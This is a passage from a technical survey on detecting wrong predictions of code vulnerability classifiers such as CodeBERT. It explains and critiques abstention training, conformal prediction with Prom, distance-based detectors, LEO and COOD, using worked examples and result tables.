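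Raising V does not by itself make a label more accurate. Changing the vector can change the final label to match the layers, or it can make the layers support a label that was wrong from the start. The method depends on the first happening more often, and so on the same unexplained signal as the reversal test. It also lacks a safeguard that rewriting has, since a rewritten function can be compiled and compared with the original. A changed vector corresponds to no particular program, so there is no new code to run, although Rathnasuriya and Yang report checking that both methods preserve the code's behaviour.

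### Training a model to abstain

All these detectors are added to a classifier after it has been trained. In *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang instead propose two ways to build abstention into fine-tuning. One adds a separate output, called an abstention head, and trains it with a loss that rewards deferring risky predictions. The other adds a "reject" class to the existing labels. Static analysers or other tools would then examine the deferred functions.

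Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, a deferral carries a penalty of c, and the predicted label is right with probability q. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so the model should defer whenever 1 − q is greater than c. If the penalty for a deferral is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when q is at least 80%.

A well-calibrated confidence score with a threshold would follow the same rule. An abstention head can therefore improve on it only by estimating q better, for example from the full 768-number vector instead of the final probabilities. The head needs examples of the model's errors to learn this. Errors on the training set are a poor guide because the model has already adjusted to those functions, so a team would have to set aside other labelled functions. A reject class would also need its own training examples.

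Rathnasuriya and Yang have not yet reported results for either design. Their experiments cover only two methods, both of which adjust the scores of already trained models with about 7 billion parameters. One is the correctness estimator described in the previous section. The other is a version of Platt scaling for models that write code, which gives errors extra weight when fitting the curve. It reduced DeepSeek-Coder's ECE on a set of Python programming problems from 22.3% to 7.2%, while ordinary Platt scaling reduced it to 10.3%.

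## Detectors that compare new code with past code

These detectors check whether a new function resembles past code, whereas the layer-based detectors in the previous section look for conflict inside the model. They can recognise some kinds of unfamiliar code but are weak at predicting errors. In one test with CodeBERT, distance from the training code had an AUC of about 0.74 for recognising unfamiliar functions and only 0.59 for recognising mislabelled ones. The tool Prom flagged every error in its vulnerability test, but the models it was checking did little better than guessing, and rejecting every prediction would also have caught every error.

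### Conformal prediction with eighteen held-out functions

Conformal prediction compares a new input with examples that the model did not train on. It uses a nonconformity score, which is higher when an example looks less typical of a given label. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to that label.

Suppose a team holds back nine vulnerable and nine clean functions and calculates each one's score for its true label. The classifier then labels `read_sample` "vulnerable" with 77% confidence, as in the earlier example, so its score is 0.23 for "vulnerable" and 0.77 for "clean". The p-value for a label is the share of examples at least as strange as the new one, counting the new one itself:

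| Label | Scores of the held-out functions | Score of `read_sample` | At least as strange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.23 | 5 of 9 | (5 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.60 |
| Clean | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.77 | 1 of 9 | (1 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.20 |

If `read_sample` is vulnerable and comes from the same source as the nine vulnerable functions, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the function has a one in ten chance of being the strangest. A team that lists every label with a p-value above 0.1 will therefore include the true label at least 90% of the time.

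Here the list contains both labels, so it is correct but useless. To include the correct label 90% of the time on Devign, the list would have to contain both labels for more than half of the test functions, based on the earlier estimate of how CodeBERT's accuracy falls as its confidence falls.

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) uses p-values to decide which of a malware detector's predictions to reject. A prediction's "credibility" is the p-value of the predicted label, which is 0.60 here. Its "confidence" is one minus the highest p-value of any other label, which is 0.80 here. This confidence is not the same as the model's probability.

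The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that every new example belongs to a known class. Code from a new project can break the first assumption, and the contest program with the missing semicolon breaks the second. Barbero and colleagues treat low credibility as a sign that an assumption has failed.

How well the test works depends on the nonconformity score. If the score is one minus the model's probability, credibility rises with the model's confidence, and the two rank the functions labelled "vulnerable" in the same order, apart from ties. An overconfident error on unfamiliar code therefore also gets high credibility. To compare the code itself, the score has to use something else, such as the distance from a function's vector to the centre of its class.

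### How Prom uses nearby examples

Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, combine the model's probabilities with distance. Their tool, Prom, works alongside an already trained model:

1. Hold back 10% of the training data, up to 1,000 examples, and calculate their nonconformity scores.
2. For a new input, find the nearest half of these examples, using the distance between feature vectors. If there are fewer than 200 examples, use them all.
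3. Multiply each example's score by a weight, exp(−d² / 500), where d is its distance from the new input.
4. Calculate the credibility of the predicted label, and count the labels that remain plausible. If there are x of them, the confidence score is exp(−(x − 1)² / 18), which is highest when exactly one label is plausible.
5. Vote to reject the prediction if both scores are below a threshold. Four different nonconformity scores each get a vote, and the majority decides.

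The weights lower the credibility of unfamiliar code. Suppose d² is 500 for all nine vulnerable functions in the example. Each weight is then 0.37, and the highest score shrinks from 0.80 to 0.29. Only that score is still above 0.23, so credibility falls from 5/9 to 1/9 (Prom does not count the new function itself), while the model's own confidence stays at 77%.

This adjustment gives up the guarantee because it shrinks the held-out examples' scores but not the new input's. Wang and colleagues instead checked the results on held-out data and found that the share of label lists containing the true label was typically within about 2.5 points of the target. The check takes less than 12 milliseconds per input on a cheap laptop.

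### Prom's test on later vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues tested Prom with 13 models on five tasks, four about making programs run faster and one about vulnerabilities. On average, Prom flagged 96% of the models' wrong predictions and 14% of the right ones.

Two double-free flaws, in which a program releases the same memory twice, show how vulnerable code can change. In a flaw from 2012, one function frees the variable `name` twice within a few lines. In a flaw from 2023, several threads can call the same cleanup routine at once, so the second release comes from another thread. A model that has learned to detect double-frees by finding two nearby calls to a `free` function would miss the 2023 flaw.

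The dataset contains 4,000 C samples from 2013 to 2023, with about 500 for each of eight types of vulnerability. Every sample is vulnerable, so the models, which include LineVul, must have been classifying the type of flaw rather than detecting whether there was one. Their accuracy was about 76% when the data were split randomly. When they were trained on samples from 2013 to 2020 and tested on samples from 2021 to 2023, their accuracy fell to between 12.5% and 15.6%, with an average of 13.5%. Random guessing among eight equally common types would give 12.5%.

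Prom flagged every wrong prediction in this test. But flagging every prediction would do the same, and 86.5% of the flagged predictions would be wrong. Judging Prom therefore also requires its precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. The paper plots Prom's precision for this test in a bar chart but does not state the number. Its average precision over all the tasks was 86%. If Prom flagged 14% of the right predictions here, as it did on average, its precision in this test would be about 98%. A precision near 86% would mean that it had flagged almost everything.

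That seems to have happened on another task, predicting whether a program would run faster on a processor or a graphics card. Prom flagged all the errors on this task, its decisions were right 58% of the time, and its F1 was 0.74. If 58% of the predictions were wrong, a program that rejected every prediction would also flag all the errors and be right 58% of the time, with an F1 of 0.73. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Prom sometimes rejects correct predictions here, and explain that probabilities over only two labels are often less informative for conformal prediction.

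Devign also has two labels, so this suggests Prom may work poorly there. With two labels, Prom would never flag anything at its published default settings, because x can only be 0, 1 or 2. The confidence score therefore never falls below 0.946, and the default threshold is 0.9. The experiment must have used other settings, which Prom can search for automatically.

### Retraining on the flagged samples

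Relabelling up to 5% of the samples that Prom flagged and retraining the models on them raised their average accuracy on the later vulnerabilities from 13.5% to 72.5%, close to the 76% from the random split.

There must have been few new labels. Even if half of the 4,000 samples were from 2021 or later, 5% of the flagged ones would be at most 100, or about 12 per type. It is surprising that so few examples could raise accuracy by 59 points. Perhaps the older and newer samples differed in some simple way, such as their source or formatting, which the models could quickly learn to ignore.

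The result is also weak evidence of how well Prom chooses samples. Since 86.5% of the predictions were wrong, a random selection would have been mostly errors too. A fairer test would compare Prom's selection with the same number of samples picked at random.

Retraining does not always help this much. CodeBERT's accuracy at recognising which problem a Java contest program solves fell by 12 points on programs with unusual syntax. Shi and colleagues retrained it on 80% of these programs, about 12,000, and tested it on the rest. The best of three retraining methods raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 82.4%. The same methods raised the score by 37 to 40 points on code search with unusual tokens, where performance had fallen further.

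New vulnerability labels also take a long time to produce. Risse and colleagues' label check took about half an hour per function, and at that pace, labelling 100 functions would take about 50 hours.

### Distance from the training code

A simpler approach leaves out conformal prediction and measures how far a function's vector is from those of the training functions. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

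D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the new function's vector, μ is the average training vector, and Σ describes how the training vectors vary. A difference counts for less in a direction where the training vectors already vary a lot.

Hu and colleagues, who created the CodeS benchmark of contest programs, found that existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not work well on code. Shi and colleagues confirmed this with newer models. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance's average AUC across several classification tasks and five models with the change in CodeBERT's accuracy on the three CodeS datasets that Shi and colleagues used.

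| What was new | AUC for recognising it | Java, 250 problems | Python, 75 problems | Python, 800 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.66 | −10.4 points | −2.7 points | −9.1 points |
| Syntax | 0.59 | −12.1 points | −15.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Date | 0.56 | – | +1.1 points | – |
| Programmer | 0.51 | 0.0 points | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |

Unusual syntax reduced accuracy the most and was harder to detect than unusual tokens. The detector could hardly identify programs by new programmers, but these did not need to be detected because CodeBERT was as accurate on them as on familiar programs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar programs, none of the nine detectors rejected more than 16% of the shifted programs for any kind of change.

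Ievtushenko and colleagues got better results by comparing each function with its nearest neighbour in the training set instead of with the average. Their score is

distance = 1 − cos(E(x), E(n))

where E(x) is the new function's vector, E(n) is the most similar training vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. They first rescale the vectors so that no direction dominates. The test data are the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions described earlier.

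The best version used the third layer of CodeBERT before any fine-tuning and had an AUC of 0.739 for recognising unfamiliar functions. Fine-tuning did not help. Using a single nearest neighbour worked better than averaging over many, probably because code is familiar if it closely matches even one training example. The 0.739 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from many combinations of layer, model and number of neighbours. The average AUC for this type of score was 0.613, and a team would need examples of unfamiliar code to find the best combination.

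Distance predicted errors less well. When Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance, a fine-tuned CodeBERT labelled 83.4% of the nearest tenth correctly but only 47.9% of the farthest tenth. Over all the functions, however, the AUC for predicting errors was just 0.593. It was 0.556 when they used distances from CodeBERT to predict the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder.

The kind of unfamiliarity matters as much as the distance. Later vulnerabilities were the farthest from the training code, with an average distance of 0.71, and CodeBERT labelled 57.4% of those functions correctly. Functions from new projects were closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy was only 51.7%. The type of flaw makes a difference too:

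| Type of flaw | Average distance | CodeBERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 0.55 | 72.2% |
| Use after free | 0.57 | 54.2% |
| Double free | 0.66 | 55.7% |
| Null pointer dereference | 0.66 | 60.0% |

CodeBERT did worst on use-after-free flaws, although it had trained on 1,636 examples and these flaws were almost as close to the training code as out-of-bounds writes. To recognise a use-after-free, a model must determine whether earlier code has released the memory. A short piece of code may not show this, even if it resembles the training code.

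Ievtushenko and colleagues also looked at the labels of a function's neighbours. Among fixed functions, CodeBERT raised false alarms on 9.4% of the tenth furthest from vulnerable training functions and 58.8% of the tenth closest to them. But a team that receives a warning does not know whether the function has been fixed. Vulnerable functions probably tend to have vulnerable neighbours too, so a warning about a function with such neighbours could still be correct.

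### Recognising new types of vulnerability

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification*, tested whether a detector can recognise a type of vulnerability missing from its training data. They trained models on one to three types from DiverseVul, then tested them with vulnerable functions of another type mixed in.

Their own detector, LEO, first learns which statements matter most for the label. It then clusters vulnerable functions by those statements and trains the network to give functions in the same cluster similar vectors. A new function's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster. In this table, "missed" is the share of functions of the new type that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar functions.

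| Training type | New type | CodeBERT, AUC | LEO, AUC | CodeBERT, missed | LEO, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper authentication | Use after free | 0.68 | 0.77 | 89% | 70% |
| Integer overflow | Memory buffer errors | 0.69 | 0.78 | 91% | 69% |
| Code injection | Improper input validation | 0.75 | 0.84 | 88% | 52% |
| Incorrect authorisation | Improper authentication | 0.79 | 0.87 | 54% | 33% |
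| Incorrect or missing authorisation | Improper authentication | 0.90 | 0.90 | 63% | 38% |

LEO was better than CodeBERT in every comparison, but it still missed at least a third of the new vulnerabilities. The two best results are the least certain. Nearly all the published miss rates for improper authentication are multiples of 1/66, so that test probably had only 66 vulnerable functions.

These AUCs do not measure whether a vulnerability classifier would have been wrong. A classifier that has never seen a use-after-free might still label one "vulnerable" because the function contains careless memory handling. Nguyen and colleagues treat recognising new types as a separate task, done before vulnerability detection to warn experts to take a closer look.

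### COOD and COOD+

*Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports much higher scores and introduces two detectors based on GraphCodeBERT. Both take a function and the comment that describes it as input.

The first, COOD, trains only on familiar pairs. It uses contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of matching items closer together and those of other items further apart. In a batch of 64 pairs, the model has to find the right code for each comment and the right comment for each piece of code. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between comment i and code j, the probability of matching comment i correctly is

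pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ / 0.07) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.07)

and training lowers −log pᵢ. The detector then treats a new pair as unfamiliar if its comment and code have a low similarity.

COOD+ also trains on unfamiliar pairs, which make up 4% of its training data, with 1% for each of the four kinds in the table below. A second classifier learns to recognise these pairs, and the final score combines the classifier's probability with the similarity.

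| Kind of unfamiliar pair | COOD, Python | COOD+, Python | COOD, Java | COOD+, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer from the website Stack Overflow | 0.866 | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.993 |
| Comment from a different function | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Comment with a fifth of selected words shuffled | 0.728 | 0.980 | 0.758 | 0.971 |
| Code with one variable swapped for another | 0.492 | 0.979 | 0.487 | 0.911 |

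The last row is the most relevant to defect prediction. A function with one wrong variable is almost identical to the original, and COOD did no better than guessing on these functions. It missed about 95% of these bugs with its threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pairs.

COOD+ detected most of the test bugs, but the same program had created the bugs it trained on. It may have learned what that program's changes look like, which would help less with programmers' own mistakes. Its need for examples also limits its use on unfamiliar code, since a team cannot collect examples of a kind of code that nobody has anticipated. The choice of encoder mattered little. Replacing GraphCodeBERT with CodeBERT left the overall AUC of COOD+ at 0.986 on Python and lowered it from 0.968 to 0.954 on Java.

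The study tested the detectors' practical value on code search, not defect prediction. Replacing 15% of the Python test pairs with unfamiliar ones lowered GraphCodeBERT's search score from 0.692 to 0.659. COOD+ scored 0.731 on search after removing the pairs it flagged. It scored 0.702 when the researchers removed exactly the unfamiliar pairs, so COOD+ must also have removed some familiar pairs that were hard to match.

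This makes sense for code search because the search model ranks functions by the same similarity that the detector uses, so a low similarity between a comment and its own code directly makes a search failure more likely. Low similarity does not directly make a vulnerability classifier more likely to fail. The researchers did not apply COOD to existing defect datasets because these usually lack comments.

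### Why a perfect detector of unfamiliar code would miss most errors

A better measure of distance would not solve the main problem, which is that most errors can be on familiar code. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 functions, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are not. It is right on 63% of the familiar functions, as CodeBERT is on Devign, and on 54% of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar code would give these counts:

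| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, accepted | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar, rejected | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The detector catches 46 of the 379 errors, or 12%, and more than half of the predictions it rejects are correct. Its AUC for detecting errors is only 0.52, compared with about 0.65 for CodeBERT's ordinary confidence on Devign. Even if the classifier got every unfamiliar function wrong, the detector would catch 100 of 433 errors.

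The result is better for a model that is very accurate on familiar code. If the model were 98% accurate on familiar code and still 54% accurate on unfamiliar code, 46 of its 64 errors would be on unfamiliar functions. The encoders reach 98% accuracy at recognising which contest problem a program solves, but their accuracy on Devign is far lower.

Distance can be more useful for judging a whole project than a single function. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar functions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 for recognising unfamiliar code means that their averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation. That is too little to classify one function, but for an average over 400 functions, the difference is more than six times the standard error, so it would be easy to notice. The true margin would be smaller because functions from one project tend to resemble each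 other.

Such a difference would show that the project is unlike the training code, but not that the classifier does badly on it. The team has to label a sample to find that out. With 100 labelled functions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a drop like the one in Prom's test, from 76% to 13.5%, but not to tell 63% from 54%.
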